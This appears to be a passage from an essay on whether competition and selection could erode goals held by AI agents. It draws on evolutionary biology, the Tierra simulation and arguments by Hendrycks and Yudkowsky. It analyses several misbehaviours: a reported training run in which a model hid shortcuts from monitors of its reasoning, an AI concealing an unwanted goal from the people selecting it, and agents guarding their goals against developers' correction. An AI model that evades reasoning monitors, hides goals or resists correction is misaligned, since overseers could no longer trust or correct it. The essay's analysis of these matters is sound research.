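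Governments can intervene too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In late June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time, because of security concerns. Controls like these don't select for models that are cheap to run. They are also easy to reverse, because the developer still has the weights.

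Customers sometimes want a model for its character. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth and protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it. Users could not run GPT-4o themselves because OpenAI had never released its weights, so they depended on the company to keep it available.

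A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide whether the model is copied. American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to a report by two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, the companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

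This case is the closest to what premise 4 describes, since cheap models are gaining copies partly because they are cheap. But a model's goals have little effect on its price, since an unused goal in the weights doesn't make it more expensive to run. A more plausible threat to these models' goals is that they are easy to customise. A company can fine-tune its copy to stop refusing certain jobs, and the original developer can't prevent this.

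### What selectors can see

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder setting can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by what they do (their "phenotype"). Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry agrees, but points out that all breeding worked this way until recently, and that people bred dogs for thousands of years by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich had already quoted Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ.

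Dog breeding is a less reassuring precedent than Boudry suggests. A breeder who wants a gentle dog can watch how it treats people for years, and so mostly selects for gentleness itself. AI developers often rely on indirect signs, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and training can change the sign without changing the behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model had improved far more than it had. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

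This happened while Google was training a single model, not choosing among several, so it is only indirect evidence about selection. Still, the same problem should arise if a developer tests many variants and keeps those whose reasoning looks cleanest. Some of them will look clean because they take fewer shortcuts, and others because they mention fewer. It makes no difference here whether Boudry is right that AI deception is only an imitation of human deception, since the developer picks the wrong model in either case. (In Harris's model, the same weakness lets deception of evaluators spread.)

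An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide a goal so that people wouldn't select against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this can't explain how selfishness first arises, because a system that schemes to preserve itself is already selfish. They add that selfishness could evolve gradually only if the designers failed to notice it and select against it for many generations. Their reply works against the claim that selection creates selfish goals, but it doesn't show that selection would remove a goal the system already had. An unwanted goal would be more likely to survive if the system hid it successfully.

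An idle goal can persist even if nothing conceals it. A silent gene uses nutrients in every cell that carries it, and natural selection acts on this whether or not anyone could measure it. A developer, however, has to detect a difference between two models before deliberately choosing the better one. Suppose two models each solve about half of 500 test tasks, and their successes are independent. Even if the models are equally good, chance will typically separate their scores by about three percentage points. The estimated disadvantage of carrying a 200-kilobyte goal was 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. The developer would have to run trillions of tasks to detect a difference that small in the success rate.

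A few companies decide which models get most of the copies. With so few decisions, chance outweighs very small differences between models, much as genetic drift does in a small population. If there were many separate decisions instead, a tiny advantage could matter by slightly shifting their results, even if no one making them noticed it.

### What a buyer saves

Suppose a company wants 100 jobs done and is choosing among five models with the same capabilities. Each costs $1 per million tokens, and a job normally takes a million tokens. These figures are invented to illustrate which goals a buyer would notice.

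| Model | Jobs finished | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| No additional goal | 100 | $100 |
| Idle goal in the weights | 100 | $100 |
| Goal described in a 50,000-token prompt | 100 | $105 |
| Goal that leads to extra checks for harm to others, using 10% more tokens | 100 | $110 |
| Goal that leads the model to refuse one job in twenty, at almost no cost | 95 | $95 |

The buyer has no reason to prefer the first model to the second. The third is slightly more expensive, but its developer can reduce the difference by shortening the prompt or training the goal into the weights. The fourth is the clearest case where a buyer could save money by choosing a model without the goal. Whether the buyer does so depends on who would suffer the harm that the checks prevent. The checks may be well worth $10 to a buyer who would suffer it, but if strangers would, the buyer may need a law or the threat of a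 lawsuit as a reason to pay more.

The last model costs the least but may still be the least popular, because it leaves five jobs undone. People are often willing to pay for more capability, so a company may choose an expensive model over a cheap one if it finishes more work. Nobody makes that choice among cells in the open ocean, where a cell that uses more phosphorus must benefit enough from it to leave more descendants.

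People do favor lean AI systems, but mainly by choosing smaller networks, shorter prompts and less computation per job. Goals come under this pressure only when they cause delays, extra work or refusals. Even then, people can decide that a goal is worth having, as OpenAI did when it held back a model that asked permission too rarely. If AI agents controlled their own copying and had to earn the computing power for it, no person would make that decision, and every pause to ask permission would leave an agent with less computing power for copies.

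## Whether populations of AI agents would evolve by natural selection

Premise 5 is that leaner variants keep their advantage for enough generations to take over. Like the other four premises, it assumes that AI agents form a population on which natural selection acts. The usual test for this comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't mention genes, so people have also applied them to ideas and software.

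In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because an army, a company and a private user want different things from them. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing models and agents imitate successful ones. Even a model trained from scratch inherits network designs and training data from earlier models. Agents that are cheaper or more accurate will spread further.

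One of his examples shows how this could weaken a goal. Suppose some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and less careful companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it will tend to do better. Hendrycks also thinks competition would work against pointless goals, which is close to what the argument from streamlining predicts. For example, an agent obsessed with making paperclips would not be very fit among agents without that obsession.

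Hendrycks sees little point in separating natural selection from deliberate selection by people, because the people who choose AI systems are under competitive pressure. Treating the two as one makes Lewontin's conditions easier to meet, but we can then infer less about goals from the fact that they are met. If customers' tastes are part of the environment, the fittest agent is whichever one customers want, and it need not be lean.

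He adds that anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible must show either that it won't occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, they would have to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that there will be little competition. This is a fair challenge, and meeting it takes more than Lewontin's three conditions.

### Strong and weak cases of evolution

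Even a population that meets the conditions may not change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives an example in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In a population of two large and two small individuals, the large ones have three offspring between them and the small ones have one. If one of the large parents' offspring is small and the rest take after their parents, the new generation again has two of each size, because the small offspring of a large parent cancels out the large individuals' higher rate of reproduction.

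Hendrycks's appendix gives stricter conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), that are sufficient for a trait to evolve by natural selection. The trait must be part of the reason its carriers leave more or fewer copies, and inheritance must not be biased in one direction. A goal that spreads by hitchhiking on a useful capability fails the first requirement, and a goal that developers keep putting back or training away fails the second.

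Godfrey-Smith later made the yes-or-no test a matter of degree. His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discussed under the same title by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how strongly they have certain features. Populations with high values on all of them are paradigm cases, in which complex adaptations can build up, while others are marginal. The table gives rough judgements of how five of the features apply to ocean bacteria and to AI models.

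| Feature | Ocean bacteria | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance (H) | High | Exact for copied weights, lower for distillation |
| Abundance of variation (V) | High | Many versions, but of relatively few base models |
| Competition over reproduction (α) | Strong where nutrients are scarce | Partial, through limited chips and customers |
| Smoothness, meaning that similar variants have similar fitness (C) | Fairly high for the loss of surplus genes | Probably high for small changes to the weights |
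| Dependence of success on an individual's own features (S) | High in large populations | Lower, because owners, contracts and laws also matter |

If H is too low, adaptations disappear faster than they accumulate. If S is low, success depends mostly on luck or position, and the result is close to drift. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats competition over reproduction as one of the core features of the paradigm cases. Cells in the sea compete for phosphorus because what one cell takes up is not available to another, but a company that copies one model to its servers may or may not be taking the space from a rival model.

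The biggest difference is probably in S. Hendrycks uses Internet Explorer to show that software evolves, but the example also illustrates this difference. Microsoft prevented users from removing the browser and required it for certain websites. It became slow and unreliable compared with its rivals, people gradually stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Selection eventually worked, but against faults that every user could notice. A slight burden would hardly have mattered compared with Microsoft's control of the computers the browser ran on.

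### What reproduces

A single bacterial cell carries the genes, competes and reproduces by dividing in two. In AI, different things fill these roles, so there are several candidates for what evolves.

Drexler's *The Resource Frame* argues that selection in machine learning mostly doesn't act on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce a model's errors, and researchers keep the network designs, training procedures and datasets that give good results. Even a poor intermediate version of a network provides information about how to adjust it, unlike an organism that fails to reproduce, which contributes nothing to later generations. The paper is right about training. If a goal increases a model's errors, training can weaken or remove it in that one model, without any population. After training, though, companies and users choose among whole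 models, which is a more familiar kind of selection.

Weights are the closest thing AI has to a genome. They vary because developers fine-tune, merge and compress them, and copies inherit everything in them. But people do the copying, and the longest lineages on Hugging Face reach only about 40 generations.

Running instances are far more numerous than models but differ much less. Instances of the same model have the same goals in their weights and differ only in their instructions, their tasks and chance. When an instance stops, whatever it learned normally disappears unless it is saved. Drexler describes fleet learning, in which many instances pool their experience in one shared update. This removes any differences the experience might have created. Each new instance is a fresh copy of the weights rather than a descendant of another instance.

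Cells in an animal's body are in a similar position. They divide and vary a little, but whether a cell's line continues into the next generation depends on whether the cell sits in the ovaries or testes, not on how well it functions. When such bodies evolved, their cells largely stopped competing with one another, though cancer cells still do. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of change "de-Darwinizing". Similarly, an AI instance that serves a busy customer may lead to more instances, but only because of where it works.

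The number of instances can be a misleading measure of population size. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that the instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all at once. If a company withdraws a model because of a security flaw, a million instances may disappear in a day. For an idle goal in the weights, that loss is a matter of chance, and it affects the goal's survival far more than an advantage of one part in a million would.

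Prompt and persona files are better candidates for natural selection than instances. People and models rewrite them constantly, a copy can inherit the whole text, and users pass them on if they work well. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of copying among 512 users. Each user had an assistant based on one of three language models and instructed to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The models had written strategies for three games in advance. After each round of games, a user compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The probability of copying was 50% when their earnings were equal and about 73% when the other user was ahead by the largest possible amount.

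In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 units, and if nobody does, each has 1. A contributor gets back 0.5 of their own unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues ran the evolution with groups of 4 and 64. In the larger groups, selfish assistants took over and total earnings were low. Concern for the group disappeared because acting on it reduced earnings, not because the instruction took up space. This is good evidence that imitation among users can remove a goal stored in a prompt, provided users care only about their earnings. Willis and colleagues describe where such a population ends up, but make no claim about how quickly a real one would get there.

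### Why competition is not enough

Firms compete, sometimes create new firms and often go bankrupt, so they seem to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection too. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that they hardly evolve, because a spin-off company resembles its parent only loosely. Much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, and a spin-off can't copy them. If no resemblance remains after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate over only four. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but people designed nearly everything that makes the surviving firms work.

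His extreme case is stars. A star that burns longer is more likely to be in the sky when we look, so stars undergo selection of a sort. But other stars don't inherit whatever made it last, and nobody expects to find stars with intricate parts that help them burn longer.

Yudkowsky argues that the amount of selection matters, and that producing complex adaptations takes a lot. He was criticizing a claim that selection must continue as long as competitors have limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. He says complex adaptations require substantial differences in both characteristics and rate of reproduction, a lasting link between the two, very faithful inheritance, and frequent births that replace much of the population. These conditions must last for many generations.

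The argument relies on the selection term in Price's equation, which is small if very few individuals differ or if the difference hardly affects reproduction. Suppose one agent in a hundred lacks some goal, and this gives it a reproductive advantage of one part in a million. Selection then lowers the goal's share of the population by about one part in 100 million per generation.

Yudkowsky applies this to self-replicating nanomachines. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed that designers encrypt the machines' building instructions so that a single changed bit would scramble them completely. A damaged copy would then fail instead of becoming a new variant. Machines might still pass on some defects outside the instructions, such as a robot arm that leaves out an atom when it builds another arm. But a machine that saved an atom might copy itself in 999.99999 seconds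 instead of 1,000, an advantage of only one part in 100 million. The machines would also use up their raw materials after relatively few generations. After that, new ones could appear only if old ones broke down.

Copying AI weights with checksums gives much the same protection, but only against accidental changes. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can change it on purpose and then copy the new version just as faithfully. Encryption can limit who does this, but not if the developer who holds the key wants a model with fewer ethical constraints.

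A comment below Yudkowsky's essay makes a more damaging objection. If nanomachines have a separate circuit that stops them replicating, a single mutation that disables it in one machine could let that machine's descendants multiply without limit. No complex structure has to evolve, because selection needs only one step. *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a related distinction between explaining how a variant first arose and why it became common. Even critics who have compared natural selection to a sieve accept that it can explain the second.

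Losing a goal is much simpler than evolving an eye. Most of Yudkowsky's requirements, and the upper region of a Darwinian space, concern features that need many steps, each depending on earlier ones. A marginal population that could never evolve such a feature might still lose a goal that puts agents at a large disadvantage. Yudkowsky's insistence on numbers is still useful because even a single step takes a long time if the advantage is small.

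### How long it would take

A lean variant that starts as one in a million takes about 14/s generations to reach half the population, assuming exact copying, a constant advantage s and no new variants in the meantime. The table converts these generations into time for three rates of copying. Six months represents an interval between major versions of a model.

| Advantage (s) | Generations | Hourly copying | Daily copying | A copy every six months |
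|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 14 million | 1,600 years | 38,000 years | 7 million years |
| 1% | 1,400 | 58 days | 3.8 years | 700 years |
| 5% | 280 | 12 days | 9 months | 140 years |

The estimated disadvantage of carrying a 200-kilobyte goal in the weights, 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, is lower than any of these. Even with hourly copying, a variant without the goal would need about 3,600 years to take over. No company, market or type of computer is likely to stay the same for that long. An agent that turns down one job in twenty has a disadvantage of about 5%, and at the same copying rate it could lose out in under two weeks.

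Hourly copying is also hard to sustain. If every agent copies itself once an hour and none are shut down, one agent becomes 16.8 million in a day. Once the available computers are full, agents can keep copying at this rate only if half the population is shut down every hour. Businesses might do this with short-lived instances, but these all inherit the same weights, so the turnover does not change their goals.

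The figures in the table also leave out the period when a variant is most likely to disappear, which is while it is still rare. In a population of a million, a variant that starts at one in a million is carried by a single agent, which may disappear by chance before it has made any copies. As a rule of thumb, Yudkowsky puts a new mutation's chance of eventually spreading to everyone at about twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance. If the advantage is only one in a million, the chance is two in a million, and the same variant would typically have to arise about half a million times before it spread to everyone.

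Hendrycks expects AI generations to become much faster than this. He suggests that agents could eventually modify their successors hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of generations could fit into a human lifetime. At a thousand generations an hour, a trait with an advantage of one in a million would take about 19 months to spread, and one with an advantage of 1% would take less than an hour and a half.

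But each generation would then last 3.6 seconds, and a goal can put an agent at a disadvantage only if it affects the agent's performance in that time. An agent that refuses fraudulent work does as well as any other until somebody offers it such work. If the offer comes once a week, nearly every generation passes without selection against the refusal, so the average disadvantage per generation is tiny. Faster copying therefore speeds up the loss of a goal only if each generation includes a test of how agents perform. For goals that rarely matter, the number of relevant tests per year may be a better guide to the speed of loss than the number of generations.

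### Tierra

Tierra, created by the biologist Thomas Ray, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that software can't be streamlined, because its programs became shorter. In Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), a run starts with one program of 80 instructions in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much space and copies itself into it one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 steps. The programs take turns using the processor. When the memory is 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors are deleted sooner.

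Ray's system also mutates programs by flipping bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. One such change causes a program to treat a marker near its middle as the one at its end. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only that much of itself. The offspring lacks the copying code but can run that of a nearby program, much as Spiegelman's RNA could rely on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. Ray called this offspring a parasite. Later programs included a type with 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar programs, and one with 27 that exploited these groups.

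In other Tierra runs, programs that could copy themselves without relying on others shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. This happened overnight, across more than 1,500 generations, in populations of at most about 1,000 programs. A 22-instruction program took 146 steps to copy itself.

In populations that small, an advantage must be fairly large to overcome drift, and some advantages in Tierra were. One surplus instruction makes an 80-instruction program about 1% longer, whereas a surplus goal doesn't make a network any longer. Even in Tierra, small differences in length often didn't affect the outcome. When Ray turned off mutation and put programs of 79 and 80 instructions together, neither eliminated the other. The 79-instruction programs had a clear advantage only against programs of about 90 instructions, and they drove a 93-instruction type to extinction.

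Another trial without mutation began with programs of twenty different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest types remained. So competition can remove longer programs without new mutations if shorter ones already exist. When Ray repeated the trial with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 types survived, including the parasite. Interactions between programs can therefore preserve types that would otherwise lose to shorter ones.

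The programs' tendency to shrink also depended on a setting that Ray chose. If every program gets the same amount of processor time per turn, short programs finish copying sooner. In some runs, Ray gave longer programs proportionally more time, so that length had no direct effect. Programs in those runs stayed at around 80 instructions for long periods, then were abruptly replaced by programs of 400 to 800. With a setting that favoured length, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. All of these runs had self-copying and random mutation, so those two things alone don't make programs shrink.

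Ray points out that computer viruses copy themselves but do not evolve. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, so he designed a simpler language in which more changes would leave a working program. Too much mutation is also fatal. One of his communities of programs died abruptly when he raised the mutation rate to a high level, which fits the condition in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) that variation must be bounded. Neural networks tolerate changes more like Ray's language than like ordinary code, since they often keep working after developers round every weight.

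### Agents that protect their goals

Unlike a program in Tierra, a capable AI agent might anticipate what selection will do to its descendants, and it would have a reason to care. If its goal is to protect rivers, successors that share this goal will protect more rivers than successors that don't. Goal-content integrity is the usual term for an agent's interest in keeping its final goals unchanged. Drexler accepts the reasoning but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A model that merely reasons about goals, or adopts one for a single task, has no such reason to keep them unchanged.

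An agent could use checksums to protect a goal in exact copies of itself, which would take almost no resources. But if it designs a more capable successor with different weights, a checksum can't show whether the successor has the same goal. The agent would have to test the successor's behaviour or examine its internal workings, and might make the same mistakes that human developers make. If an agent uses 1% of its resources for this testing and its growth is proportional to the rest, the testing puts it at a disadvantage of about 1%, which is more than 20,000 times the estimated disadvantage of carrying the goal.

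Even perfect protection only stops variants without the goal from arising within the agent's own lineage, as premise 2 requires. It doesn't affect rivals that never had the goal. Suppose half of a population has a goal, and the other half lacks it but has a 1% advantage. The share of agents with the goal falls to one in a million in about 1,400 generations, however faithfully they pass it on.

The agents might do better if, besides protecting the goal, they put off acting on it until the competition was over, like the probes in Shulman's example. This wouldn't work for a goal such as honesty, though. They could also try to limit competition, by agreement or by controlling which agents can run, much as an animal's body keeps its cells from multiplying freely.

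Goal protection would not necessarily be good for people, because an agent could preserve a harmful goal as effectively as a good one. An agent that guards its goals against competition also has the same reason to guard them against a developer who wants to correct them.

### How AI agents could come to resemble Tierra

AI agents would resemble Tierra's programs only if they controlled their own copying, for example by renting servers with money they earned and starting new copies whenever they could afford to. Computing power would also have to be scarce enough that new copies displaced old ones, and the copies would have to differ in ways that nobody corrected. Finally, having a goal would have to slow down copying.

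Agents that keep their goals in prompts or memory files could meet these conditions most easily. Suppose such an agent has a language model tidy up its notes each time it copies itself. Rong He's experiments suggest that such general rewriting often drops content that doesn't affect performance, so variants without the goal would keep arising by accident. If the notes about the goal made the agent 5% more expensive to run, agents without them could grow from one in a million to half the population in 12 days of hourly copying.

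Selection would act against scruples that lost an agent work, wherever the agent stored them. But it would have almost no effect on a goal in the weights that never changed what the agent earned or spent, even among agents that copied themselves.
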